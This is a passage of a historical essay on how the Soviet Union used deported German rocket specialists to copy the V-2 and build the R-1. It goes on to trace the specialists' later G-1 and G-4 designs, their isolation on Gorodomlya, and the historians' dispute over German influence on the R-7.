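By October the institute had assembled and tested twelve missiles and had parts for about ten more. RussianSpaceWeb also cites a Russian source that puts the number of finished missiles at 25, which may include some of these sets of parts.

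German industry did much of this work. Besides the orders to Zeiss, railway firms built two trains of laboratories, workshops and sleeping cars so that crews could test and launch missiles on empty steppe. Chertok thought the Soviet Union could not have provided similar conditions at home in the first two years after the war.

### Learning side by side

Soviet engineers learned mostly by doing the work. RABE had no Soviet specialist in the hydraulic motors that moved the missile's rudders and vanes until Georgiy Stepan, a young engineer with no background in them, arrived in 1946. Under Pilyugin he learned how the motors were built and enough theory to continue on his own in the Soviet Union, and he helped fit them to the missiles.

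The whole group learned from the final electrical tests, in which engineers laid each missile on its side and checked all its systems together. Each of the twelve missiles showed at least ten faults. Lamps lit when they should have stayed dark, and short circuits sent smoke out of the missile. The testers had to understand the logic of the circuits well enough to tell whether the equipment had failed or the operator had made a mistake. Officers from a new army missile brigade also came to the laboratories and tests because their commander insisted.

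Harrison writes that the Germans grew reluctant to share what they knew, since it was their only bargaining power with their employers and the source of their privileges. A German engineer with a degree received sixty eggs and twelve pounds of meat a fortnight, while most of his neighbours were short of food. The Soviet engineers sometimes feared sabotage, but the German historian Manfred Bornemann, whom Chertok quotes, called the atmosphere exceptionally friendly. Korolev was courteous but distant, and German engineers later recalled that he used them as little as he could.

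### The decree of 13 May 1946

On 13 May 1946 Stalin signed a decree that put a special committee under Georgy Malenkov, a senior party official, in charge of all rocket work. The decree finally assigned long-range missiles to Dmitry Ustinov's Ministry of Armaments and gave it a new research institute near Moscow, NII-88. The institute's first task was to reproduce the V-2 and a German anti-aircraft missile from Soviet materials.

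The decree also required Soviet specialists in Germany to work alongside each German to acquire his skills. The government set aside 70 million marks and $2 million for supplies and equipment, beyond what it could take as reparations. Yet the same decree told Malenkov's committee to settle the transfer of the German specialists to the Soviet Union by the end of the year, and ordered ministries to have housing ready for several hundred of them by 15 October. The Germans did not know this, and neither did many of the Soviet engineers who worked with them.

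### The night of 22 October

Ivan Serov, the head of Soviet security in Germany, organized the deportation, code-named Operation Osoaviakhim. In early October he called the institute's leaders to a closed meeting and asked them to list only the Germans who might be useful in the Soviet Union. The people who chose the names had therefore worked with the candidates for up to a year. According to Siddiqi, Gaydukov gave Serov 152 names. Serov told the engineers that their only other task was to hold a farewell banquet and get the Germans drunk.

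About 200 people attended the banquet in Bleicherode, ostensibly to celebrate the first dozen missiles. The Soviet hosts had orders not to drink. At four in the morning hundreds of army trucks drove into the town, and at each house an interpreter woke the family and read out an order to leave for work in the Soviet Union. Chertok dates this to 23 October, but Siddiqi and RussianSpaceWeb's *German A-4 team in Moscow* both give the usual date, 22 October.

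Chertok remembered the Germans as obedient and the soldiers as helpful. One engineer pretended to have poisoned himself and asked for a promise that he would keep working with Pilyugin. Gröttrup's wife, Irmgard, refused to leave without her two cows, so the officers added a wagon for them. The archivist, whose husband was a prisoner of war in the Soviet Union, was indignant that nobody had come for her, and the officers let her board. But in Irmgard Gröttrup's own account, she tried to slip out of the back door and met a soldier with a gun. Serov had said relatives could stay behind if they wished, but the written order required each specialist to be ready with his entire family.

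### How many went, and why

The same operation took place across the Soviet zone. RussianSpaceWeb describes a target list of 2,200 specialists, which came to 6,000 to 7,000 people including their families. Of the specialists, 1,250 were in aviation, 500 in rocketry, and 350 in radar and radio. Harrison gives a higher total of 3,000 to 3,500 specialists, about 2,800 of them in aviation and rocketry. In both accounts, rocket specialists were a minority, and most of the rest went to aircraft teams.

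Far fewer than 500 rocket specialists seem to have gone to the Soviet Union. Siddiqi gives 152, or 495 people including their families. RussianSpaceWeb gives 177 specialists and uses the figure of 495 only for those under NII-88. Siddiqi's count may therefore omit some of the Germans who went to other organizations, such as the 23 at Glushko's engine bureau. Of the 177, at least 112 had a degree and only 27 were workers. The Soviets took the designers and left thousands of mechanics and craftsmen behind, so Soviet workers would have to learn the manufacturing largely on their own.

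Moscow was giving up an arrangement that worked, but its officials had long worried about secrecy. On 7 May 1946 an artillery officer, Aleksandr Mrykin, complained to Serov that too many Germans were involved and that they could see Soviet plans for later missiles. FIAT had raised much the same objection to Paperclip. Bleicherode was also close to the western zones, and some employees lived across the border. The Allies had agreed to dismantle Germany's arms industry, and the Soviet Union was rebuilding part of it. If the other powers found out, they could demand inspections.

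Harrison says the exact motive is unknown, and suggests that the breakdown of peace talks in Paris may have influenced the timing. But the government had ordered the aviation ministry in April to move 1,400 German engineers and workers, and the housing deadline dates from May. Moscow was evidently already planning to end the work in Germany while Institute Nordhausen was still hiring.

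## Launching and copying the V-2 in the Soviet Union, 1946–1950

The deported specialists reached Moscow on 28 October 1946. The highest published count of rocket specialists among them is 302. This is well above the figures from Siddiqi and RussianSpaceWeb, probably because about a third of the 302 came from outside the Nordhausen group. Ninety-nine specialists went to NII-88's main site near Moscow, and 76 design engineers to its branch on Gorodomlya, an island in Lake Seliger about 240 kilometres to the northwest. Another 43 joined NII-885, an institute for guidance and radio systems, and 23 joined Glushko's new engine bureau at Khimki, just outside Moscow.

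American intelligence estimates differed. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Early History of the Soviet Missile Program (1945-1953)* estimates that about 50 Germans came at first and that 350 to 400 were at work by 1948. This declassified account seems to rely largely on what the Germans reported after their return. The Soviets had taken most of them in a single night, so the increase probably reflects what the Americans learned later rather than new arrivals.

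NII-88 gave the Germans work on the V-2 and possible new missiles. They were to advise on the Soviet copy, help lay out factory floors, prepare missiles for assembly from German parts, improve the V-2's engine and design another with 100 tons of thrust. But according to the American history, they spent their first six months writing, and continued the V-2 documentation they had begun in Bleicherode. That documentation already covered stability theory, manufacturing procedures and the specifications for accepting finished parts.

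Soviet engineers had written a thirteen-volume study of German rocketry by the time Korolev came home in February 1947. They found fault with the V-2's frame, propellant tanks and warhead container, but accepted that they had much to learn about guidance. The shortage of documents that had hampered the search teams in 1945 must have been much less serious by then, yet the Soviet copy took almost four more years to enter service.

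### The launches of autumn 1947

In late July 1947 the government chose a test range near the village of Kapustin Yar, on dry steppe about 90 kilometres southeast of Stalingrad, and scheduled the first launches for that autumn. Officials from the Ministry of Armaments held a meeting at Gröttrup's house, after which he had to collect his winter clothes and leave for an unknown destination. Anatoly Zak's *Tests of the A-4 rocket in Kapustin Yar* takes this scene from the memoirs of Gröttrup's wife. Chertok denied that she had ever been at the range, but Zak finds that Russian witnesses confirm most of her description of it.

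About 2,200 people, including thirteen Germans, gathered at Kapustin Yar. They had two batches of missiles, one assembled in Germany and the other at NII-88, mostly from German parts with some Soviet ones. Soldiers were still building the most essential facilities when the rocket train arrived. The crew had trouble with the fuelling but fired an engine for the first time shortly after midnight on 17 October, on a test stand made of equipment shipped from Germany.

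The first launch followed on 18 October. The ignition failed, so three Soviet technicians ran to the fully fuelled missile and replaced the pyrotechnic device that should have lit the engine. The missile took off at 10:47, flew 206.7 kilometres and came down about 30 kilometres to the left of its target. The people at the launch site heard that it had flown the full distance before they knew that it had strayed, and Ustinov hugged Korolev and danced with him. Zak adds that the impact site had no large crater, which suggested that the missile had broken up before it hit the ground.

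Two days later a second missile turned sharply to the left and disappeared into the clouds. A voice on the loudspeakers announced, half-jokingly, that it had fallen in the densely populated Saratov region. Serov, the security chief who had organized the deportation, asked the engineers to find out whether this was true, and they took his request as a threat to their jobs. The missile had in fact landed 231 kilometres from the launch site and 181 kilometres from its target, so it must have flown roughly 45 degrees off course.

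Ustinov immediately decided to consult the Germans. Siddiqi credits Kurt Magnus and Johannes Hoch with finding the cause of the guidance failure, but he does not describe the fault or how they found it. According to Zak, Gröttrup summoned two colleagues from NII-88, and a security officer tried to get them drunk on the flight so that they would not work out where the range was. They started work as soon as they landed and quickly solved the problem. The two colleagues were presumably Magnus and Hoch, although Siddiqi says both men travelled to the range with the other Germans in early autumn. Each of the thirteen Germans received a bonus of 15,000 rubles. By Siddiqi's figures, that was two and a half months' pay for a specialist with a doctorate and six months' pay for Korolev's deputy, Mishin.

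Magnus's background was in gyroscopes, not rockets, so he was probably drawing on his general knowledge of gyroscopes and two years of work on the missile's instruments rather than remembering a repair from Peenemünde. Such expertise is useful for faults that nobody has seen before, because no archive can contain the answer. But the test reports in the Peenemünde archive, which the Americans held, might have described this same fault. The episode is therefore good evidence that the Soviet engineers needed help in October 1947, but weaker evidence that the help had to come from a person rather than from documents.

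The diagnosis let the tests continue, but did not make the missiles reliable. The crews launched the last two on 13 November. Siddiqi counts eleven launches, five of missiles built in Germany and six of missiles built at NII-88, and writes that only five of the eleven reached their targets. If the first two are among the failures, four of the nine launched after the diagnosis also missed. According to the American history, there were twelve launches and the series ended in December.

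By then the Soviet Union had used up about half of its V-2s. The US Army had far more and had launched 25 in 1946 alone, so its engineers could study the missile's weaknesses in flight and move on to more advanced designs. Siddiqi thinks the shortage of captured missiles led the Soviet Union to manufacture its own. American engineers also copied the V-2's engine, but they had no comparable need to manufacture the whole missile.

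### Copying the missile

Korolev thought copying the V-2 as the R-1 was a waste of time, and in January 1947 he asked for permission to begin the R-2, a missile with twice the range. The government refused because it wanted Soviet industry to learn how to manufacture and operate a long-range missile, starting with a design that already worked. In Cohen and Levinthal's terms, it was using the R-1 to build absorptive capacity.

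In a letter to the committee in charge of rocket work, Korolev warned that making the R-1 would involve more than copying German technology and substituting Soviet materials. His engineers had to adapt the missile to Soviet factories. They changed the guidance and control system partly to suit Soviet production methods, and they redesigned the tail and the instrument compartment to increase the range, according to Siddiqi. The R-1's stated range of about 270 kilometres (168 miles) was still shorter than the German missile's, which was 200 miles or more.

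Materials were a serious obstacle. A drawing can show the type and thickness of a metal sheet, but that is little help to a steelworks that has never made the metal. For the R-1, Soviet industry had to develop ways of producing large sheets of special steels and magnesium alloys, along with new cables, relays and sensors. It also needed new welding methods and a protective coating for the warhead. Each missile used about five tons of liquid oxygen, which boils away at normal temperatures, so the Ministry of Armaments had to develop equipment to store it, move it and load it into the missile.

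Pilyugin may have been right that Soviet aircraft factories could rivet the missile's body, but some of the metal was new to them. The drawings and finished V-2s could not solve this problem. A German metallurgist could have explained how his old firm made an alloy, but Soviet workers would still have needed furnaces, rolling mills and practice to make it themselves.

Even simple parts were hard to get. Siddiqi describes engineers searching through their own possessions for springs and screws while they worked on the R-2. The R-1 came from the same institute in the same years, so its engineers probably faced the same shortages. Siddiqi also thinks quality control became much more important, because one badly assembled part could now destroy an entire missile. The engineers had already learned from the electrical tests in Germany how easily this might happen.

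Conditions at NII-88 discouraged careful work. The institute had taken over a wartime artillery factory, and water lay on the floors of the production buildings after rain. The heating did not work, and one engineer recalled that it was colder inside the workshops than outside. Designers spread their drawings on equipment boxes because they had no tables. At least half of the design bureau's staff were waiting for a single room for their families, and many workers lived in crowded barracks or tents. Engineers also had to help build workshops and housing, tend gardens and work on collective farms. At least 1,832 people left the institute in 1946. When workers leave at this rate, a factory loses the skills they have just learned, and new recruits have to start again.

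The institute also had nowhere to test a complete engine. In July 1947 it set up a branch with static test stands about 17 kilometres north of Zagorsk, near Moscow. The first engine its staff fired there was the Soviet copy of the V-2's.

Siddiqi notes that in early 1947 most of the effort in the defence industries was going into the atomic bomb, and the means of delivering it was clearly secondary. Some of the missile program's delay may therefore have come from the government's priorities rather than from any difficulty with the V-2.

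### Glushko and the 23 German engine specialists

Glushko's task looked harder than Korolev's, because the V-2's engine had about forty times the thrust of the strongest engine he had developed before the war. But he had a good deal to start from. After the test firings at Lehesten, he moved its equipment and materials to Khimki. He also brought together about 150 colleagues from the wartime prison design bureau. The Khimki factory had been building a transport aircraft under licence, so its workers were used to making a foreign design. Glushko's bureau tested V-2 engines there and prepared to manufacture the copy, which he called the RD-100.

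Accounts disagree about what the Germans at Khimki contributed. In one version, Glushko used the 23 specialists to master the German engine and improve it, and let them go once he no longer needed them. They returned to Germany by September 1950. Siddiqi writes that NII-88 sent about twenty German propulsion experts to Glushko's bureau, but that he was evidently not interested in using them and they soon had to go back to NII-88.

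The Germans' late departure makes the first version somewhat more plausible. Glushko had little reason to keep highly paid foreigners near Moscow for almost four years if he had no use for them, although the security services might have kept them there for their own reasons. But neither version includes a specific engine problem that the Germans solved. The sources do record who found the cause of a fault in the Kapustin Yar tests.

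Glushko soon improved on the copied engine. For the R-2 he designed the RD-101, which reached 35 tons of thrust by burning more concentrated alcohol at a higher pressure. He could do this because he understood the engine well enough to change it, whether that understanding came from the Germans or from his own test firings.

### The R-1 from 1948 to 1950

In April 1948 the Council of Ministers formally ordered the development and testing of the R-1, and NII-88 began building the first missiles in May. The engineers planned to launch about a dozen to check the design and the new manufacturing methods, then about twenty more to remove any defects they found.

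Siddiqi writes that nobody invited the Germans to Kapustin Yar this time, but according to RussianSpaceWeb, at least some of them were there. This disagreement matters because the launches are the best available test of what the Soviet engineers could do without help.

Equipment failures stopped the first two launch attempts in mid-September. An R-1 left the pad on the 17th, but its control system failed and it veered about 50 degrees off course. In Siddiqi's account, it flew almost horizontally and landed only ten kilometres away. According to RussianSpaceWeb, which dates the launch to either the 15th or the 17th, it nearly reached its planned range. The engineers seem to have found the cause quickly, since they launched another missile soon afterwards. That one also failed, because of a faulty oxygen valve in the engine. If Siddiqi is right that no Germans were there, the Soviet engineers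 had diagnosed a control failure on their own, a year after they had needed Magnus and Hoch to do it.

On 10 October 1948 an R-1 flew 288 kilometres, becoming the first long-range missile built in the Soviet Union to fly successfully. The series of launches ended on 5 November. Fog had forced the crew to postpone at least one launch, and a technician had died while checking a new gangway to the missile.

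Siddiqi counts nine successes in twelve launches, but the officials judged success by distance, and each of the nine flew about 300 kilometres. Only one missile landed inside the 16-by-8-kilometre target area. In another account he cites, there were only nine launches, again with one missile on target. Distance depends mainly on the engine and on shutting it down at the right speed, but accuracy also requires the gyroscopes and controls to keep the missile on course. The copied engine therefore seems to have worked fairly well by late 1948, while the guidance did not. Pilyugin had correctly predicted that the instruments would be the hard part.

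The artillery officers who would have to use the missile were displeased. Their representative, Marshal Yakovlev, argued with Ustinov about the results, and the dispute between the two sides lasted several years. According to the online encyclopedia Knowledge (XXG), the R-1 entered service on 28 November 1950 and was essentially useless as a weapon.

The Soviet Union took a little over five years to go from the first work at Bleicherode to a missile in service, while the Germans had taken about eight to go from the first plans for the V-2 to its first use in combat. The comparison is rough, because Germany was developing the missile for a war and the Soviet Union was recovering from one. Even so, a finished design, captured parts and several hundred specialists saved the Soviet Union less time than one might expect. It did not have to repeat the years of work needed to make the V-2 fly properly,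 but it still had to set up production almost from the beginning.

### What the Germans could solve

The Germans helped most with problems that a few people could solve using their own knowledge and some equipment, such as the guidance failure of 1947. On Gorodomlya, German guidance specialists built a missile trajectory simulator in only a month, and it then went to NII-88. Gröttrup directed the construction of the special railcar that served the launch pad at Kapustin Yar. His group also designed its own successor to the V-2, but it never flew.

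Soviet engineers could probably have solved many of these problems themselves, but it would have taken them longer. They learned quickly from working with the Germans. According to the American history, the Germans remarked that their Soviet colleagues had "advanced with astonishing rapidity". The Germans may also have spared the Soviet Union some failed launches, which mattered because it had only about twenty-five V-2s.

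The German specialists could do much less about production, which, according to Siddiqi, involved thirty-five research institutes and eighteen manufacturing plants. Only the Soviet government could order these organizations to make a new alloy or relay and pay for the machinery, and their own workers had to learn to make the same part consistently. This work later helped the same suppliers produce larger missiles much more quickly.

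The Soviets also had to coordinate suppliers that answered to different ministers. NII-88 belonged to the Ministry of Armaments, Glushko's bureau to the aviation ministry and NII-885 to the ministry for communications equipment, while the chief designer of gyroscopes worked for the shipbuilding ministry. In November 1947 Korolev formed a Council of Chief Designers with Glushko, Pilyugin and the three men responsible for radio control, gyroscopes and launch equipment. The six had begun meeting informally in Germany, and the council let them settle technical questions without going through their ministries. Unlike the German specialists, its members had authority over designers in their own institutes.

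Guidance required German specialists who could find faults in gyroscopes and control circuits, and Soviet factories that could make instruments accurately enough to avoid those faults. According to the American history, the Soviet Union kept a few German guidance specialists until at least 1956, three years after most of the other Germans had gone home, apparently because guidance was still causing special problems.

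## Isolation of the Germans and the dispute over the Soviet debt to them, 1947–1958

While Soviet factories were learning to make the R-1, Gröttrup wanted to design its replacement. He proposed one, the G-1 (later called the R-10), to the leaders of NII-88 on 4 June 1947. It was to fly 600 kilometres, the same range as the R-2, which Korolev was already trying to get approved.

The R-2 and the G-1 shared some origins. In early 1946, Mishin and another Soviet engineer had begun work in Germany on a longer-range V-2. That summer General Gaydukov asked the Germans how they would improve the V-2, and they sent him about 150 recommendations, most of them ideas from wartime Peenemünde. According to Siddiqi, the Soviet side accepted half of them and asked for more work on the rest. Features common to the R-2 and the G-1 may have come from this list, so the resemblance alone does not show who copied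 whom.

### The G-1

The V-2 carried a lot of unnecessary weight because its tanks sat inside a separate outer shell and the whole missile had to withstand the heat of falling back through the atmosphere. The G-1's warhead would separate from the body, so only the warhead needed protection from that heat. The walls of both propellant tanks, made of very thin aluminium or steel, would also serve as the missile's skin. Gas diverted from the combustion chamber would drive the turbopump, so the designers could leave out the V-2's hydrogen peroxide equipment and save about 180 kilograms. They also moved much of the guidance equipment to the ground, and a radio beam would mark out the missile's course.

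*G-1*, an entry in the online Encyclopedia Astronautica, lists the missile's empty weight as 1.87 tonnes, compared with 3.17 for the V-2, although at take-off the G-1 would have been much heavier than the V-2, at 18.4 tonnes. The speed a rocket can gain depends on the logarithm of the ratio of its full mass to its mass after the propellant is gone. With a one-ton warhead, that ratio is about 3 for the V-2 and a little over 6 for the G-1, which gives the G-1 roughly 60 percent more speed. Range grows approximately with the square of speed, so the G-1 could have flown more than twice as far on the same fuel. The Germans later promised a range of 810 kilometres.

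Korolev's R-2 also had a separating warhead, but only its alcohol tank formed part of the outer skin. His engineers left the oxygen tank inside a shell because they could not predict how it would behave in flight.

### Korolev's opposition

Chertok recalled that Korolev, who had spent years imprisoned while the Germans developed the V-2, opposed the G-1 more for personal than for technical reasons. He told Smithsonian magazine, in an interview for *The Rest of the Rocket Scientists*, that Korolev also saw the Germans as potential competitors. Ustinov and other officials wanted to give Gröttrup a free hand, and for some months they made Soviet departments at NII-88 do calculations for him. Siddiqi thinks this diverted resources from the R-2 and delayed it.

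Korolev stayed away from the first review of the G-1, on 25 September 1947. Mishin went and argued that Soviet industry could build the R-2 with the technology it had, whereas the G-1 would require a radical reorganization of testing and manufacturing. The argument suited Korolev, but it was probably right. The same factories were struggling to make the R-1, and in late 1950 the first twelve full R-2s all missed their main objectives, even though the R-2 was a more cautious design than the G-1.

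Gröttrup suggested that both projects go ahead independently, but the Ministry of Armaments could not afford both. A merger was also unpromising, because Korolev would not have worked under Gröttrup and would probably have excluded the Germans from any project of his own. The reviewers postponed the decision and asked for a more detailed design.

Gröttrup's group presented the G-1 on 18 December 1948 according to Siddiqi, or on 28 December according to Smithsonian magazine and the encyclopedia. The encyclopedia says the reviewers thought the G-1 was better than the R-2 in many respects but accepted that Soviet factories could not yet make it. According to Siddiqi, the reviewers let the Germans continue their design work but refused to build the missile.

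### The G-4

The Germans went on to design larger missiles. The G-2 was to fly 2,500 kilometres using three of the G-1's engines and drop two of them in flight. Its design omitted the graphite vanes that had steered the V-2.

In April 1949 Ustinov came to Gorodomlya and gave the Germans three months to outline a missile that could carry a three-ton warhead 3,000 kilometres. He did not tell them that Korolev's engineers were designing the R-3 to the same requirements. The Germans proposed the G-4, or R-14, a cone 25 metres long with a single engine of 100 tons' thrust. It had no fins or rudders, and a swivelling nozzle for the turbopump exhaust kept it from rolling.

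According to the U.S. Department of Defense history produced by the National Security Agency, the Germans designed the G-4 for launch from an underground silo. When the Soviets cut the payload by 30 percent, the Germans took this as a sign that the missile would carry a nuclear warhead. Two of the Germans also designed an underground factory that could build the missiles, launch them, and make liquid oxygen from the air.

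On 1 October 1949 Korolev and two other leaders of NII-88 came to the island to hear about the G-4. They took the design back with them, and the Germans heard little more about it. On 7 December the institute's council approved the R-3. *G-4*, another Encyclopedia Astronautica entry, says that the reviewers compared the two missiles that day and found the G-4 superior. *The Forgotten Rocketeers* (Kokonos and Johnson, 2019) also says that Soviet planners preferred it. But Siddiqi describes only an enthusiastic approval of the R-3, and it would be odd for the council to approve the missile it thought worse. The R-3 did not go into production either, so the G-4's failure to reach production is little evidence of its quality.

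In the last large project, the R-15, a rocket would carry up a winged missile and release it. Stalin reportedly supported the project strongly. The Germans doubted from the start that it was practical, and it never got past an intermediate design.

### Work on the island

By May 1948 nearly all the Germans at NII-88's main site had moved to Gorodomlya. About 150 specialists lived there with their families, almost 500 people in all, behind barbed wire and under armed guard. Kurt Magnus called it a "Gulag-de-luxe". Werner Albring, who led the work on aerodynamics, describes life there in his memoir. The children went to school, and the adults put on plays and concerts and built a tennis court.

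High-ranking Soviet commissions came to examine the designs, but according to Albring's *Gorodomlya Island*, the Germans never learned what happened to the designs and took no part in testing or producing missiles. The island had workshops and test stands, but Gröttrup complained that the Soviets had allowed only a few of the experiments he had planned. In December 1948 he told his visitors that continuing with the G-1 was pointless unless his group could do experimental work.

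Mick writes that in 1946 Gröttrup had better conditions and more influence over his own work than von Braun did, because the Soviet Union was already spending heavily on rockets and the United States had no program for the future. After the deportation, Soviet managers wanted the Germans' ideas but let only their own engineers build rockets. The Germans could influence targets or resources only if a powerful Soviet official took their side.

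Mick found that the Germans gradually became less useful. They had trouble adapting to the way Soviet research worked, and the authorities withheld its results from them, so their knowledge went out of date. This is plausible for missile designers, who learn a great deal from failed launches. Soviet engineers launched dozens of missiles between 1948 and 1950, and the Germans on the island saw none of the data. Their high salaries and the cost of isolating them also made them expensive, and the industrial ministries wanted to be rid of them.

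The Germans under Glushko at Khimki fared no better. Smithsonian magazine reports that they had to stop working on an improved V-2 engine and do lesser jobs, such as designing foundations for industrial buildings. This supports Siddiqi's view that Glushko had little interest in using them.

### Holding back

Mick's account of the Germans' motivation draws on Soviet ministry and trade union records as well as memoirs. In the first two or three years, many specialists believed that the sooner they fulfilled the plan, the sooner they could go home. But when they finished a project, they received a bonus and a new assignment, and they began to suspect that good ideas would only prolong their stay. Some on Gorodomlya were already limiting their efforts in 1947 and 1948, and after 1949 many leading scientists refused new responsibilities. Most of the others did what their managers required but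 stopped suggesting anything new.

Ustinov reported in February 1950 that a significant number of the Germans in his ministry showed no initiative and no longer cared about plan targets. The director of an aviation factory had made a similar complaint two months earlier. Former captives later gave much the same account, which makes it more credible because their interests were opposed to the managers'. Each group still had a motive for saying this, since managers could blame the Germans for disappointing results and former captives had reason to describe themselves as reluctant.

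The specialists' suspicion was well founded. When Gröttrup refused to work on a new anti-aircraft system, most of the group refused too. The few who were willing went to another laboratory and returned to Germany several years after the last of those who had refused. Smithsonian magazine seems to describe the same episode, reporting that Gröttrup resigned as head of the group at the end of 1950 and that Johannes Hoch took his place. Four days later, Hoch and five supporters left for Moscow to join an anti-aircraft missile team led by the son of Lavrenty Beria, Stalin's former security chief.

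Threats were of limited use against this kind of resistance because, as Mick points out, an employer cannot tell whether a scientist is unable or unwilling to be creative. He thinks high pay and privileges worked better than fear, but these did not include what most of the Germans wanted, a date for going home.

Some kept working hard, for different reasons. Ferdinand Brandner, who led an aircraft engine group, pushed his staff because he thought technical success would get them home, and many of them hated him for it. A specialist at another factory said he could not live among enemies, yet his managers reported that he worked well. Hoch was more sympathetic to the Soviets and, according to Chertok, applied for Soviet citizenship.

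Political opinions were therefore a poor guide to who would work hard, and colleagues could also punish those who did. In one chemical factory, most of the Germans refused to speak to a highly motivated colleague who was openly antifascist.

Open protest was risky. In 1949 thirteen specialists at one institute stayed away from work for a week after their contracts ran out, and they got nothing worse than a one-year extension. But in 1950 Soviet courts sentenced two men to 25 years in prison as ringleaders of a half-day strike. Causing trouble could also delay a specialist's return, as could being too useful. The Ministry of State Security kept the most outspoken critics in the country for up to two extra years.

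### Going home

On 29 March 1950 the Ministry of Armaments cut off the Germans' access to classified material, and in April it ended their work on long-range missiles. The American history dates this to 1951, perhaps because Soviet visitors kept asking for technical advice until then. In early 1951 young Soviet engineers also came to Gorodomlya to learn from the Germans.

The first group left the island in December 1951 and the second in June 1952. Gröttrup and the last seven others received permission in November 1953 and left within a week.

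The Soviets delayed the Germans' return partly to let their knowledge of Soviet work go out of date. Mick writes that leading scientists had to stay for between one and five years after completing their original projects because they knew too much about recent Soviet work. He also finds that isolation had made their knowledge obsolete, but a specialist who was too out of date to help Korolev could still tell a foreign government what the Soviets had asked him to design, and who had asked.

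The Soviets were right to worry about leaks. Most of what the West learned about Soviet rocketry in the 1950s came from interviews with returned German specialists, according to Siddiqi (2008), in *Soviet rocket man was known in West*. Gröttrup wrote a report for the CIA in 1954. Even so, the isolation had worked quite well. A long 1953 CIA report listed Chertok and Gaydukov among the people in the program, but the agency's declassified records rarely mention Korolev and never as a leading scientist. Korolev had missed both main meetings on the G-1, and Siddiqi suggests he skipped the second to hide his importance from the Germans.

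A few specialists remained in Moscow on five-year contracts after 1953. Siddiqi says their work had nothing to do with missiles, while Kokonos and Johnson write that the last of them worked on guidance and radar, among other things, and left in 1958. A five-year contract signed in 1953 would have ended in 1958.

### German ideas in the R-7

On 21 August 1957 the R-7, the first Soviet intercontinental missile, made its first successful flight. On 4 October another R-7 put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. Western newspapers gave much of the credit to the Germans from Gorodomlya, but the East German press denied that those Germans had played any part.

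The argument has continued among historians. Olaf Przybilski, of the Technical University of Dresden, pointed out in 1997 that Gröttrup's group had proposed cone-shaped rockets and that the R-7 and Korolev's later moon rocket, the N1, also had conical forms. Chertok wrote in his memoirs that the R-7 had no German "birth marks". The introduction to the series, summarizing Chertok, in *Rockets and People*, says that Korolev's team quickly outgrew German technology. The designs themselves give each side some support:

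| Feature | V-2 | G-4 | R-7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body | One stage with large fins | One cone without fins | A core and four tapering boosters |
| Fuel, burned with liquid oxygen | Alcohol | Alcohol | Kerosene |
| Main engines | One, of 25 tons' thrust | One, of 100 tons' thrust | Five, each with four combustion chambers |
| Turbopump drive | Hydrogen peroxide | Gas from the combustion chamber | Hydrogen peroxide |
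| Steering | Rudders and exhaust vanes | Included a swivelling nozzle for pump exhaust | Small swivelling engines and rudders |
| Launch site | Mobile platform | Underground silo | Open pad |

The R-7's tapering boosters are the best visible evidence of German influence. Korolev had been briefed on the G-4 in October 1949, so he could have taken the idea from it. But a taper also suits the R-7 for a reason that did not apply to the G-4. Each booster leans inwards and pushes on the core near its own tip, and a narrow top lets four of them fit around the core.

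**Arrangement of the stages.** All five of the R-7's main engines light on the ground, and the boosters fall away while the core continues to burn. In September 1947 Mikhail Tikhonravov, who had designed the first Soviet liquid-fuel rocket, set up a group at a military institute to study multistage missiles. The group produced a preliminary report that December, before the Germans worked on the G-2. His engineers favoured clusters because they doubted they could soon develop an engine that would start in a vacuum, as an upper stage would have to. In March 1950 Tikhonravov proposed launching a satellite with a cluster of R-3s, and Korolev supported him publicly. The Encyclopedia Astronautica calls the R-7 essentially a cluster of G-4s or of R-3As, a test version of the R-3. Since the R-3A was a Soviet design, this description does not settle whether the arrangement came from the Germans.

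**Tanks.** The R-2's load-bearing tank is unlikely to have come from the G-1, although the same encyclopedia says it did. Korolev's engineers had settled the R-2's main features by April 1947, and Gröttrup proposed the G-1 in June. The list of 150 recommendations from 1946 is a more plausible German source. Both of the R-3's tanks were load-bearing, as in the G-1. The G-1 is a more likely source for this feature than the G-4, because NII-88 had known about the G-1's tanks since 1947, while Korolev's team finished the R-3 draft in June 1949, four months before he went to hear about the G-4.

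Kokonos and Johnson single out the G-4's swivelling nozzles as an influence on later Soviet missiles. Like the G-4, the R-7 had no vanes in its exhaust, but its small steering engines burned their own propellant, whereas the G-4's nozzles used waste gas from the pump. The Soviet engineers may have adopted the general idea, but they used a different mechanism.

*The Germans and the Development of Rocket Engines in the USSR* (Przybilski, 2002) claims that German experts did the basic development behind the engines of even today's Soyuz, a descendant of the R-7. Przybilski worked in the archives of Moscow enterprises and interviewed surviving specialists, so his claim deserves to be taken seriously. How much it proves depends on which experts he means. The R-7's pumps ran on hydrogen peroxide, like the V-2's, rather than on the alternative that Gröttrup's group had proposed. This suggests a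 debt to the wartime engine, which Glushko could have studied in captured hardware, but it does not show that he needed help from the Germans at Khimki.

Siddiqi draws the same distinction between German technology and the Germans. He thinks Soviet engineers might have floundered for years without the V-2, and he calls the Germans an essential catalyst in restoring its production. But he describes their influence after 1947 as marginal. He quotes a 1960 CIA assessment that the Germans had helped the Soviets get results much sooner, but that there was no reason to think the Soviets could not have succeeded alone.

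One episode in his own book suggests that "marginal" may be slightly too strong. After the first R-2 failures in 1950, Pilyugin built an electronic device to simulate how steering affected the missile. He based it directly on the work of Hoch, who knew nothing about the R-2 tests. A simulator can improve a missile's guidance without leaving a trace in its shape or engines, so looking for German "birth marks" on the R-7 would not detect this kind of help.

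Albring was convinced that the rocket that launched Sputnik was a genuine Soviet development, which the Germans had only "supported and helped". His opinion is some evidence for this, because he could have claimed more credit for himself. But he completed the manuscript in 1988 in East Germany, whose press had denied any German role, and he had never seen what Korolev's engineers did with his group's reports.

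The American history has the same gap in its evidence. It says that, as far as the Germans knew, the Soviets had not produced or deployed any of the weapons the Germans worked on, but that the German projects, especially the R-10 and R-14, laid the groundwork for later missiles and let the Soviets "leap years ahead". The first statement does not rule out borrowing, because Soviet engineers could have used ideas from a missile they never built. The second would need evidence from inside the Soviet design bureaus, which the returned Germans could not provide. The claim that German help saved the Soviets years is easier to defend for 1945 to 1947, when the two sides worked together. Kokonos and Johnson write that Chertok himself acknowledged such a saving, which he could consistently do while denying that the R-7 was German.

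Some of the missing evidence may still exist. Irina Suslina, a former doctoral student of Albring's, gained access to the once-secret archive on Gorodomlya and published her findings in 2009. Historians can use such records to establish what the Germans designed and when. To show what Korolev used, they would need his bureau's working papers for the R-3 and R-7, especially any notes or calculations that cite the German reports. The minutes of the council meeting of 7 December 1949 should show whether anyone judged the G-4 superior. Dated drawings and test reports from Khimki could show whether the Germans there developed any feature of the R-7's engines before Glushko's own staff did.

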